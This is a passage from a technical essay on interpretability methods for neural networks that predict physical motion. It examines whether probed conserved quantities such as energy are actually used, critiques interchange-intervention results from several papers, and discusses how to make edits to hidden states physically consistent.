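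Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the transformer "likely" uses the matrix exponential for frictionless oscillators, but acknowledge that it might use other methods too. Their evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the phrase "if and only if" implies.

All three intermediates come from the same two parameters, ω₀ and Δt. Anyone who knows AΔt can calculate e^(AΔt), and the reverse is nearly always possible. Finding one of them in a hidden state therefore can't show which method the network uses. To address this, Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone. Probes for the other two intermediates scored about as well on these states as on the real ones, so the evidence for the other methods could be a by-product of the matrix exponential. Repeating the test with states generated from AΔt would show whether the evidence for the matrix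 exponential could also be a by-product.

The third criterion can give the wrong answer for both used and unused variables. If network A multiplied its stored energy by 100, energy would explain almost all of the variance in its hidden state, but the network would still not use it. If network B divided its energy by 100 before storing it and multiplied it by 100 in the output layer, energy would explain almost none of the variance, even though the prediction would still depend on it.

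Replacing a whole hidden state shows that the new state contains enough information for the later layers to make a prediction, but not which part of that information they use. A state built from the matrix exponential also contains the frequency, the time step and cos θ, and the later layers might use only one of them.

There is a simple method that needs only cos θ. Without friction, the positions at equal time steps satisfy

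xₙ₊₁ = 2 cos θ xₙ − xₙ₋₁

exactly, for steps of any length. A network could estimate cos θ from earlier positions and never use the velocity. With friction, a similar rule with two coefficients works for both underdamped and overdamped motion, so it would also explain why the networks generalised from one to the other.

Both methods predict normal motions equally well, but they respond differently to an edit. Suppose ω₀ = 1, the time step is a quarter of an oscillation, the present state is x = 0.6 and v = 0.8, and the previous position was −0.8. An edit then changes the encoded time step to a sixth of an oscillation, so that cos θ becomes 0.5. The matrix exponential predicts x = 0.99. The rule that uses two positions predicts 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, because the previous position still belongs to the old time step. This prediction is outside the oscillation's range of −1 to 1, but its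 error is only 0.41, while guessing the average position, zero, would give an error of 0.99. Since both methods beat guessing, telling them apart requires measuring the size of the response rather than counting the models that beat guessing.

### Edits that open a dormant pathway

An edit can also produce exactly the right output through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated this with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x:

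h = (x, 0, x),  y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries the input x to the output. The first also holds x but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

If the input is 1 and the donor's input is 5, an interchange of the third unit gives h = (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. An interchange along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units, gives the same output. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the edit spreads that difference over both units, so the hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This edit passes the strictest numerical test, yet neither of the two units contributes to a normal prediction. Ablation doesn't expose the problem either, because removing v from the state (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of zero, the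 same as removing the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. They searched for a direction that would make the model behave as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. In one layer, they found a direction that reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, although exchanging the entire layer slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the next step, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the running total of the layers' outputs reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model now tended to prefer the wrong name. After the same removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

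In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to calling this an illusion. In their view, such effects reflect the geometry of hidden states, because normal variation in a network can include directions that the next layer ignores. They also argue that the test rejects good directions. When they apply it to the third unit of the toy network, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

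That figure arises because removing the ignored part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues do not rescale it to length 1, although the interchange formula requires this. After rescaling, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one combination of the three units, and both directions reduce to it. The test therefore doesn't distinguish a good direction from a bad one here. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden units turns the misleading direction into the faithful one.

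Wu and colleagues point out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they treat as a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a part that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Both points have some merit, but exchanging the whole layer provides the most useful evidence. If exchanging a single direction has a large effect and exchanging its entire layer has none, the effect probably depends on a combination of values that does not occur in normal runs. An experimenter who edits energy in a dynamics model can make the same comparison with little extra work.

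### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

All the edits so far act along straight directions, but a network might store energy in a curved form. An experimenter could allow for this with an alignment map φ, an invertible function that transforms the hidden state so that one coordinate is the energy. The experimenter swaps that coordinate for a donor's, then applies the inverse of φ to return to an ordinary hidden state.

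Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, such a test can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network. The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as numbers stored on a computer do.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. Every layer has some hidden state that leads to each possible output.
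4. The steps of the algorithm can be matched in order to the layers.
5. The network gives correct answers.

In the proof, each hidden state identifies its input, so the map φ can treat every state separately. It can then send each exchanged combination to a hidden state that happens to produce the answer the algorithm requires, which means φ itself performs the algorithm's computation.

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. On the same naming task, they tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the order of the names. With flexible maps, language models with random, untrained weights matched the algorithm's answers almost perfectly after interchanges. Two small trained models that could not do the task could also be aligned with the algorithm. With linear maps, by contrast, alignment success rose roughly in step with the model's ability at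 the task in the model they followed through training.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a limited amount of data will reveal it. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Linear maps are also open to doubt, since they sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network gave correct answers. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in this case but say they cannot justify the preference formally, and they recommend deciding case by case.

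Testing on new examples exposes a map that has memorised its training data, but not one that calculates the physics itself. Network A stores q, p and an unused E. Suppose φ converts q and p into an energy, (q² + p²)/2, and an angle. An interchange that raises this energy from 0.5 to 2 changes (0.6, 0.8) into (1.2, 1.6), and the network correctly predicts (1.6, −1.2). The same edit works at every energy and every point of the swing. By this test, network A uses energy as fully as network B does, although A's output layer ignores the energy value that the probe found. Anyone who claims that a network uses a variable therefore has to specify where the value is stored and which maps were allowed, and has to settle both before looking at the outputs.

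## Conserved quantities that are present but not used

The exact rule for the spring shows that a network that encodes the position and momentum doesn't need the energy to predict the next state. The same is true of pendulums, orbits and fluids, because a conserved quantity is always a function of the full state.

Other tasks do depend on energy. Suppose a network receives q and p and has to predict the turning point, the greatest distance the mass will reach, which is √(2E). The states (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) lead to different next states but the same turning point, 1. The network therefore has to combine q and p into the energy or an equivalent quantity, such as the amplitude.

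Liao and Cao built their experiments around the contrast between conserved quantities that are present in a network and those it uses. They argue that the training target determines whether a network uses one. Their paper is a July 2026 preprint, and no independent replication appears to have been published. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already reported that, in synthetic language tasks, probes can recover a property with high accuracy even when the task doesn't need it.

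The argument that energy is redundant assumes that the network has the exact state. Suppose the position is 0.6, but a noisy sensor gives the momentum as 0.9 instead of 0.8. A network that has estimated E = 0.5 from earlier readings can correct the momentum to √(2 × 0.5 − 0.6²) = 0.8. Liao and Cao acknowledge that predicting the next state from the full state is the worst case for finding that a network uses a conserved quantity.

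Scoring a network on short-term motion also does little to penalize errors in energy. On an ideal spring, Greydanus and colleagues found that an ordinary network and one designed to conserve an energy-like quantity had almost the same test loss, but the ordinary network's energy error was about 450 times as large.

### The transfer correlation

Liao and Cao trained small networks, each with fewer than 100,000 weights, on six simulated systems. They froze each network and fitted a linear probe for the conserved quantity at the hidden layer where the probe worked best. They then drew random pairs of states, replaced one hidden state's value along the probe's direction with the other's (an interchange), and let the network finish its prediction. This single-step interchange affects one prediction, not a long run.

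For each pair, let Δφ be the difference in the conserved quantity between the donor and the original state, and Δg the change that the edit causes in some output g. The transfer correlation is

τ = correlation between Δφ and Δg

over all the pairs. Liao and Cao calculated it for two outputs. One was the network's prediction of the next state, and the other was an output that depends on the conserved quantity, as the turning point depends on energy. As controls, they repeated the edit along random directions and along the direction of a probe fitted to shuffled labels, both of which should give a τ of about zero.

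| System | Conserved quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, output that needs the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, feedforward network | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Pendulum, recurrent network | Energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Pendulum, transformer | Energy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| LC circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
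| Wave on a line | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Kepler orbit | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Two masses on a spring | Total momentum | 0.98 | −1.02 | none given |
| Wave on a line | Total momentum | 0.99 | −0.71 | none given |

In an LC electrical circuit, charge oscillates like a mass on a spring. The near-zero scores are not limited to networks that receive the state directly, since the recurrent network and the transformer received a short history of the motion instead.

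The pattern for energy and angular momentum is consistent, but the individual numbers are not very reliable. A correlation can't be lower than −1, so the −1.02 must be some other quantity, and elsewhere Liao and Cao give −0.69 for the same system. The more conservative estimator they used for significance tests lowers the pendulum's score from 0.97 to 0.17 and the central-force system's from 1.00 to 0.73. The central-force and Kepler systems obey the same inverse-square law, yet their angular momentum scores are 1.00 and 0.35. Liao and Cao describe the Kepler system as chaotic, but two bodies under this law follow regular orbits.

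### Quantities that are weighted sums of the outputs

Unlike energy, total momentum is a weighted sum of the velocities that the network predicts. For two masses of 1, it is v₁ + v₂. If the output layer is linear, the predicted momentum is also a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden state. Editing the momentum direction will therefore usually change the predicted velocities, whether or not the network represents total momentum separately. Liao and Cao set these cases aside as confounded. Energy contains squared terms, so it has no such direct link to the outputs.

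This would explain why the prediction changes, but not why τ is negative. If an edit raises the encoded momentum, a network that conserves momentum should predict a higher momentum.

Liao and Cao tested their explanation by training a new output for asinh(P) on the two masses, where P is the total momentum and asinh is a curve that flattens for large values. The score rose from −1.02 to 0.60. They attribute this to the change in the output's algebra alone, but the task changed too, because the original output was the full next state and the new one depends only on momentum. A better control would keep the next state as the target but express the velocities as asinh(v₁) and asinh(v₂).

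The algebraic explanation also undermines Liao and Cao's main conclusion. They write that the next-state score is "not measuring whether the invariant is useful" but how much of it already shows up in the outputs. Both imaginary spring networks output q and p, but only B uses its stored energy. If the relation between energy and those outputs determined the score, A and B would get the same score.

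### What Liao and Cao retrained

Liao and Cao claim that the same direction in the same hidden state goes from unused to used when the training target changes. Whether their results support this depends on which parts of the network they retrained.

For the small systems, the paper describes training whole networks on either the next state or the conserved quantity. It also describes the second output as a small head, an extra model trained to produce the conserved quantity from frozen hidden states. It isn't always clear which procedure produced a given score. For the wave, the paper reports that a probe recovered energy with an R² of only 0.13 from the next-state network and 0.99 from a network trained on energy. The 0.99 in the table therefore appears to come from a different network than the next-state score listed with it. The wave is then not an example of energy that is decodable but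 unused, because energy was hardly decodable from the next-state network.

If the head is linear and trained on frozen hidden states, a high score is guaranteed. The probe estimates energy as w · h + b, and a linear head trained on the same hidden states to output the same quantity will have nearly the same w and b. The interchange changes w · h by exactly the difference between the donor's encoded energy and the original's. The head's output changes by that amount, so τ is close to 1 regardless of what the rest of the network does. For example, we could attach a head to network A that outputs its unused energy value. Replacing 0.5 with 2 would change the head's output from 0.5 to 2, but network A's own prediction would not change.

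The same reasoning largely applies to a small nonlinear head, although it is more flexible. A high score confirms that the edit changed the encoded energy in a way another model can decode. This is useful for checking the edit, but it isn't evidence that the network would use energy under a different target.

Retraining the whole network is a fairer test of the claim about training targets, but the result is still nearly inevitable. If a network outputs energy through a linear last layer, that layer is itself a linear probe for energy. A turning-point target is only slightly less direct. With a pendulum's constants set to 1, the turning angle θ_max satisfies cos θ_max = −E, where E = ω²/2 − cos θ, θ is the current angle and ω is the angular speed. A pendulum that passes the bottom at ω = 1 has E = −0.5 and swings up to 60°. The network could compute the turning angle without a separate step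 for energy, but its output would still increase with energy.

### A zero correlation can hide a changed prediction

Liao and Cao take a τ near zero to mean that the edit left the prediction essentially unchanged, but τ can also be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel.

The next-state output g is defined as the prediction projected onto the output coordinate that is sensitive to the conserved quantity. If this is a fixed coordinate, such as the predicted position, the test can miss even network B's use of energy. Raising B's stored energy from 0.5 to 2 changes the predicted position by +0.8 at one point in the swing (from 0.8 to 1.6) and by −0.8 half an oscillation later (from −0.8 to −1.6). Over a full oscillation, the changes for any pair of energies average to zero, so τ is zero even though the network uses energy exactly as the physics requires.

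Calculating the energy of the predicted state would solve this problem, and network B would then score 1. But that output can miss other changes. If an edit shifts the predicted position q by d, the prediction's energy changes by

qd + d²/2.

With d = 0.4, a prediction of (0.8, −0.6) gains 0.40 in energy, while a prediction of (−0.8, 0.6) loses 0.24. Over symmetric data, the first term averages to zero, so the average gain is 0.08 for both d = 0.4 and d = −0.4. Suppose that raising the encoded energy shifts the predicted position 0.4 to the right, and lowering it by the same amount shifts the position 0.4 to the left. The transfer correlation is then zero, although the edit moves every prediction.

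The comparison with random directions doesn't resolve this objection, because their effects cancel in the same way. A random direction could change every prediction substantially and still score zero. Liao and Cao also report slopes, but these are signed averages too. Squared distances between the edited and unedited predictions don't cancel, so comparing their average for energy edits with their average for random edits of equal size would show whether the energy direction has an unusually small effect.

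Another simple check would be to replace the entire hidden state with the donor's. In a network without side routes, the prediction must then match the donor's. Energy calculated from that prediction would give a τ of about 1, while a fixed coordinate would give about 0 on symmetric data. Any output that scores zero after a complete replacement can't show that energy is unused.

### Copies of energy outside the edited direction

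Liao and Cao also found signs that editing a single direction misses other copies of the energy. They trained pendulum networks of different widths and measured τ for an output that gives the energy.

| Units in the hidden layer | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² for energy | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| τ for the energy output | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

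They attribute the fall beyond 16 units to redundancy, saying that wider networks spread energy over more directions, so an edit to one direction misses more of it. They conclude that their positive scores are lower bounds. The same reasoning applies to the scores near zero, but they treat those as evidence that the network doesn't use energy. With 64 units, the score was only 0.19 even when the output was energy itself, so a network that made moderate use of energy to predict the next state could easily score close to zero.

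In measurements on four systems, the rest of the network undid between 76% and 99.9% of an edit's effect within one step. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a similar problem in language models, where Elazar and colleagues removed a property from one layer but could often still recover it from a later layer with a linear probe.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes two measures that would help here. Completeness is how fully an edit changes the target property, and selectivity is how well it leaves other properties alone. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness. For the pendulum, an experimenter could train a separate energy probe on a later layer and check whether it outputs the donor's energy after the edit. If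 it still outputs the original energy, an unchanged prediction is only weak evidence that the network does not use energy.

Liao and Cao partly address the problem by editing subspaces of 5 and 16 dimensions as well as single directions. The slopes for the next-state prediction remained close to those for random directions. This would be good evidence against surviving copies if any use of energy would show up in the output, but cancellation could produce the same result. In a layer of 16 units, for instance, a 16-dimensional edit replaces the whole hidden state, so the prediction has to change.

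### Poseidon, a pretrained fluid model

Liao and Cao repeated the test on Poseidon-B, a model with 158 million weights that Herde, Raonić and colleagues trained in *POSEIDON* on 77,840 simulated flows. The flows came from six families, four of compressible gas and two of incompressible fluid. The model takes a lead time and the flow at one moment, and predicts the flow after that lead time.

Liao and Cao used 512 flows from one of the incompressible families. The flows, which they call real trajectories, come from a numerical simulation. A linear probe recovered kinetic energy from the model's deepest encoder layer with an R² of 0.92. When they swapped the encoded energy, τ was 0.06 for the model's own prediction and 0.85 for a head trained on the same frozen layer. The 0.85 was nearly guaranteed, as described above, so the claim that the model doesn't use energy depends on the 0.06.

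That score has another problem in this model, because information about the velocity can reach the output without passing through the edited layer. Poseidon's encoder compresses the flow to a coarse grid and its decoder expands it again, and Herde and colleagues connected the two at every level. If the decoder computed kinetic energy from information carried by those connections, editing the deepest layer would not remove it.

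Liao and Cao also tested a long interval. They set the lead time to 1, and Herde and colleagues ran these simulations to time 1, so a prediction from the initial flow covers the whole simulation. The result extends the finding from small time steps to a long one, but only for an edit in one part of the model. Kinetic energy is also a sum of squared velocities, so cancellation remains a concern.

Liao and Cao then compared kinetic energy with the total of one velocity component, using artificial flow fields. In the deepest encoder layer, editing either quantity had almost no average effect on the prediction, with slopes of 0.0032 for energy and −0.0007 for total velocity. In a decoder layer near the output, the slope for total velocity was 0.158, about seven times that for random directions, while the slope for energy was 0.0002. A probe recovered both quantities well from both layers. These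 results support their account of weighted sums, since total velocity is a weighted sum of the outputs and becomes hard to separate from them near the end of the network. They don't rule out that the model uses energy earlier.

### Does the gap predict failure?

Liao and Cao also claim that their measure can predict which models will fail under new conditions. They define the gap as the difference between the two transfer correlations. Across the twelve models with a planted shortcut, they report a correlation of 0.97 between the gap and out-of-distribution accuracy, while their probe scores did not distinguish the models.

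The correlation is as high as 0.97 because the models fall into two tight groups. The six that failed had an average gap of about −0.13, and the six that generalised averaged about 0.66. Almost any measure that differs between two such groups will have a correlation close to 1 or −1 with accuracy. The experiment shows that the gap separated models that relied on the shortcut from models that didn't, but not that a slightly larger gap goes with slightly better accuracy.

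The gap also changes meaning within the paper. Liao and Cao advise other researchers that a large gap means the network represents a quantity without using it, but in their shortcut experiment, the models that use the quantity have a large positive gap. Someone who followed the advice could reject the six models that generalised and keep the six that failed. Liao and Cao leave the same test on a large model's actual task to future work.

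Language models provide better evidence for the general idea. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether individual answers would be correct on five tasks. In one task, the model had to say whether a price fell between two bounds, and the unfamiliar versions included prices in lira instead of dollars. To judge an answer, their best method took the internal value that interchanges had shown the model to use and inserted it while the model processed other questions that it answered correctly. If the answer didn't carry over to those questions, the method predicted that it was wrong.

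Huang and colleagues scored each method by how reliably it ranked correct answers above wrong ones. On unfamiliar inputs, their best method improved this score by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods, which included probes trained without checking whether the model used the decoded information. On familiar inputs, it did about as well as the model's confidence or slightly better. This supports using interventions to predict failures, but the tasks did not involve conserved quantities.

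### Energy over many steps

A single-step test can't show whether keeping track of energy would help in a long run. Bao tested this with the energy-like quantity found in the video-prediction network DreamerV3. During a 50-step prediction without new video frames, the quantity drifted from its initial value. Bao corrected the hidden state z after each step with the rule

z ← z − α(C(z) − C₀)∇C(z)/|∇C(z)|²

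where C is the energy-like quantity, C₀ its initial value, ∇C the direction in which it rises fastest and α the strength of the correction. At α = 0.4, the correction reduced the error in the predicted images by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three networks trained on a frictionless pendulum. Holding random polynomials of the hidden state constant instead usually made the predictions worse, with a median increase in error of 53.9%.

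The improvement was small, and Bao fitted the quantity on the same motions used to test the correction. In one network, the best of 20 random polynomials reduced the error by 21.9%, far more than the energy-like quantity did. In the other two, none improved predictions more consistently than the energy-like quantity across the tested strengths. The drift shows that the networks did not keep the quantity constant by themselves, and the correction suggests that doing so would have slightly improved their long-run predictions.

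### The evidence that survives

Liao and Cao's central argument is that accurate prediction doesn't require energy, and that argument doesn't depend on the transfer correlation. The objections to their edits also don't affect their finding that a probe barely recovered energy from the next-state wave network. That finding shows that a network trained on next states may not even encode energy in a form that a linear probe can recover.

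They found the same thing in a pendulum network with a hidden layer of only two units, from which a linear probe recovered energy with an R² of about 0.003. That network can't be storing energy as one of its two numbers, as network B does, because a linear probe would have recovered it. It probably stores something close to the angle and speed. The wider pendulum networks, from which a probe recovers energy almost perfectly, may work the same way, but the near-zero transfer correlations don't establish this.

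## Editing variables that constrain one another

Liao and Cao replaced a network's encoded energy and left the rest of its hidden state unchanged. The energy of a real spring or pendulum is a function of its position and momentum, so it can change only if at least one of them does. The correct prediction after the edit depends on whether position, momentum or both changed.

### One energy, many states

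Take the spring with m = k = 1 at q = 1 and p = 0, where its energy is 0.5, and suppose an experimenter sets the encoded energy to 2. Every state with q² + p² = 4 has this energy. Three of them are:

| What stays the same | State with energy 2 | State after a time step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase (the angle on the circle) | (2, 0) | (1.99, −0.20) |
| Position, with the mass moving outwards | (1, √3) | (1.17, 1.62) |
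| Position, with the mass moving inwards | (1, −√3) | (0.82, −1.82) |

Network B, which stores energy and an angle, would give the first answer. A network that stored energy, position and the direction of motion would give the second or third. These networks make identical predictions for normal motions. An experimenter who expected the position to stay the same would count network B's prediction as a large error, even though it follows the law exactly.

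Some combinations of requested values are physically impossible. For example, a spring stretched to q = 1 has a potential energy of 0.5, so its total energy cannot be 0.1.

Another option is to make the smallest change of state that gives the new energy. From (1, 0) this leads to (2, 0), the same result as keeping the phase. This agreement depends on the units. From (0.6, 0.8), the nearest state with energy 2 is (1.2, 1.6), which also keeps the phase. If the experimenter records position in units a tenth as large, a change in position counts ten times as much, and the nearest state becomes (0.60, 1.91) in the old units, almost the same result as keeping the position. The smallest change to a hidden state is just as arbitrary, because it depends on how strongly the network scales each quantity.

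The experimenter can avoid the choice by calculating the energy of the predicted state, which is 2 in all three rows of the table. However, every point on the circle passes this test, including points unrelated to the original motion. A stricter test requires the experimenter to decide beforehand what should stay the same.

The problem is worse if a network stores q, p and E and uses all three. Setting E to 2 then leaves a hidden state that encodes q = 1, p = 0 and E = 2, a combination that is impossible for a spring with k = 1. One network might rescale q and p to fit the stored energy and predict (1.99, −0.20). Another might average the stored energy with the energy it calculates from q and p, get 1.25, and predict (1.57, −0.16). Both networks are exactly right on normal inputs, and physics doesn't determine which response to the edit is correct. A consistent edit avoids this by changing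 the encoded variables together, so that they still satisfy the relations between them.

### Mass, pressure and flow

The same ambiguity arises whenever a law relates several quantities. Suppose a body of mass 1 glides at speed 1 and an edit doubles its mass. If the velocity stays the same, the momentum doubles. The speed falls to 0.5 if the momentum stays the same instead, or to 0.71 if the kinetic energy does. A network that predicts the body's next position could correctly use any of these three speeds.

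An equation of state relates a gas's pressure, density and temperature. In an ideal gas, pressure is proportional to density times temperature, so an edit that doubles the pressure could double the temperature at the same density or double the density at the same temperature. Doubling the pressure of a simple gas by compressing it without letting heat escape would multiply the density by 1.52 and the temperature by 1.32. In the gas layer that Internò and colleagues studied, the internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure, so no consistent edit can change one without the other.

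Incompressible flow also constrains the velocities at neighbouring places. Its velocity field must have zero divergence, so as much fluid enters every small region as leaves it. Suppose fluid enters a square cell at speed 1 through its left side and leaves at speed 1 through its right. If the experimenter raises the speed on the right to 2, more fluid leaves than enters. The experimenter could restore the balance by raising the speed on the left to 2, or by letting fluid in at 0.5 through both the top and the bottom. Either change unbalances the neighbouring cells, so their velocities must change too.

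Simulation programs often repair such a field with the smallest change that removes the divergence. For this cell alone, that would undo part of the edit by reducing the outflow on the right from 2 to 1.75 and bringing in an extra 0.25 through each of the other sides. Velocity also determines the pressure in such a flow, up to a constant, so a fluid model steered towards a stronger vortex should change its pressure field as well.

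### Quantities that an experimenter can edit alone

Stiffness is different because a spring can have any stiffness at any position and momentum. An edit to k therefore has one correct outcome if the experimenter holds q, p and m fixed. Changing k from 1 to 4 at (q, p) = (1, 0) should give (0.98, −0.40) after a time step of 0.1. This edit also raises the energy to 2, so it is another way to reach that energy.

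Stiffness is a free parameter, while energy is a derived quantity. Kantamneni and colleagues also changed free parameters when they edited frequency and time step in oscillator transformers. Position and momentum at a single instant are free too, because a spring can start from any combination of them.

A spring's stiffness k can be changed independently, but this may not be true in the network's hidden state. If the network also stores the frequency or the energy, editing only k leaves those at their old values, so a consistent edit must change them too.

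### Hidden states that no input produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that mixing parts of two normal hidden states can easily produce an abnormal one. Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. An edit that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. They proved that some pair of states can be mixed to give a point outside the normal region for almost any shape of region, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

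The spring's states with energy of at most 0.5 fill a disc of radius 1 in the plane of position and momentum. Combining the position from (1, 0) with the momentum from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which has an energy of 1, twice that of either original state. This state lies outside the disc, so a network trained only on states in the disc has no training examples of it.

Grant and colleagues also found such departures in three common kinds of edit to trained networks: adding the average difference between two groups of states, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and interchanging learned subspaces. They do not conclude that these methods are invalid. An abnormal state is harmless if later layers do not use the abnormal part, just as network A does not use its stored energy.

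An abnormal state can also make an edit succeed through a dormant pathway, as in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of three hidden units is positive. They tried to turn class B inputs into class A by adding the average difference between the classes. For one input, this worked only because it activated the third unit, which is silent for every normal input of either class. In an extended version of the network, the edit also made a third class easier to trigger. A separate context value had to exceed only 0.75, compared with at least 1.25 for unedited inputs. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would have missed this side effect. For a physical model, the equivalent precaution is to test an edit both in free motion and before a collision.

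In tests on four language models, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that an edited state's distance from normal states did not reliably separate misleading successes from genuine ones. Liu and Chen added pathways that stayed inactive on all their normal prompts, then switched them off to see which successful edits depended on them. They scored each detection method by how often it ranked a success through an added pathway as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance to the nearest normal state scored at most 0.62 on a subject–verb agreement task and between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task, where the misleading edits were usually closer to normal states than the genuine ones.

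Their alternative restricts every later unit to the range it has in normal runs with the same output, then measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. It scored 0.82 or more when an added pathway pushed individual units out of range. When each unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. An inconsistent energy edit is an example of this harder case, because q = 1, p = 0 and E = 2 can each be normal for some spring in the data, but not together.

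The added pathways show only that such failures are possible. In unmodified versions of GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their normal range. On the agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit, in which the search for a direction excluded those that normally carry the answer.

### Earlier time steps and other layers

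A transformer can also read the hidden states it computed for earlier time steps. Suppose its inputs put the mass at positions 0.98, 0.995 and 1, at intervals of 0.1, and an experimenter edits only the hidden state for the last one. If the edited state represents position 2 and velocity 0, the mass must jump from 0.995 to 2 in one step. A mass that had been swinging with energy 2 would have been at 1.96 and 1.99 at the two earlier time steps.

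An edit to (1, √3) fits the earlier positions better, because a hammer blow could change the momentum without moving the mass. The experimenter therefore has to decide whether the edit represents a different motion from the start or an event at that moment. The earlier hidden states must also change if the edit represents a different motion, but should stay the same if it represents an event. However, a network trained only on undisturbed springs may predict the motion after a blow incorrectly because the event is unfamiliar, even if the network uses momentum.

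Recurrent networks store information about the past in a single hidden state, which they update at every step. They cannot access earlier hidden states, so a contradiction can arise only within the edited state.

The network may also recover the old energy within the same time step. Many networks add each layer's output to a running total, so q and p can remain available after an early layer has computed the energy E. If a later layer recalculates E from q and p, it replaces the edited value with the old one.

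### How to make an edit consistent

Simulations can supply states in which all the variables agree. To raise the spring's energy without moving the mass, the experimenter can run the network on a simulated spring at (q, p) = (1, √3) and copy from the resulting hidden state. Replacing the whole hidden state guarantees consistency but reveals little about which part of the state matters. Copying only the energy direction is more specific but leaves the original momentum in place. As a compromise, the experimenter can copy every direction in which the two states differ, which for this pair should cover momentum and energy but not position. The experimenter can then use separate probes to check that the edited state satisfies E = (q² + p²)/2.

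Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps edited states close to normal ones. For each edit, they average the hidden states of normal inputs that have the intended values, and penalise the edited state's distance from that average. On a small artificial task, the penalty reduced the gap between edited and normal states from 0.032 to 0.007, with no loss of accuracy. It also improved edits on classes that were not used to find the subspace. Grant and colleagues caution that staying closer to normal states reduces the risk of a misleading success but does not remove it.

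The average of several normal states can be abnormal when the intended values don't fully determine the state. The states (1, √3) and (1, −√3) both have position 1 and energy 2. Their average is (1, 0), which has energy 0.5, so the target of the edit would be the original state. Similarly, in the small network that Grant and colleagues built, the average of the two normal class A states gives a score of zero, so the network would not assign it to class A. The experimenter can avoid this by also specifying the sign of the momentum, or by using individual donors instead of averages.

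In a transformer, a consistent edit must also cover every earlier position and every layer from which the model could recover the old value when computing its output. Probes fitted after the edit can locate these positions and layers.

Longer predictions can also test an edit. An edit might shift the predicted position for one step but leave the rest of the hidden state encoding the old swing, so the next prediction returns to the old motion. Liao and Cao tested a single step because errors that build up over a long run can obscure the direct effect of an edit. The experimenter can allow for those errors by comparing the edited run with the network's prediction after it receives the changed state as normal input.

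### A velocity edit followed for twelve steps

A different Liu and Chen (2026) combined several of these remedies in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They trained a recurrent network with 496,200 weights and a hidden state of 192 numbers to predict the motion of two discs that bounce off each other and the walls of a square arena. The network received noisy positions and velocities for the first five time steps, nothing for the next two, and one more observation at the moment of the edit. It then had to predict twelve steps without further observations.

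Each edit changed one velocity component of one disc by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 in either direction. Both positions and the other three velocity components stayed the same at that instant, while kinetic energy, relative velocity and later collisions changed according to the simulator. Treating velocity as the free variable settled in advance which other quantities should change with it. The network had also trained on motions with sudden velocity changes of this kind.

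The method has four steps:

1. Run the network on 1,024 pairs of motions, with and without a velocity change, and subtract the two hidden states in each pair.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of these differences.
3. Fit a linear rule that predicts how far to move along each direction, given the original physical state and the requested change.
4. For a new motion, add the resulting vector to the hidden state once, then let the network run for twelve steps without further observations or corrections.

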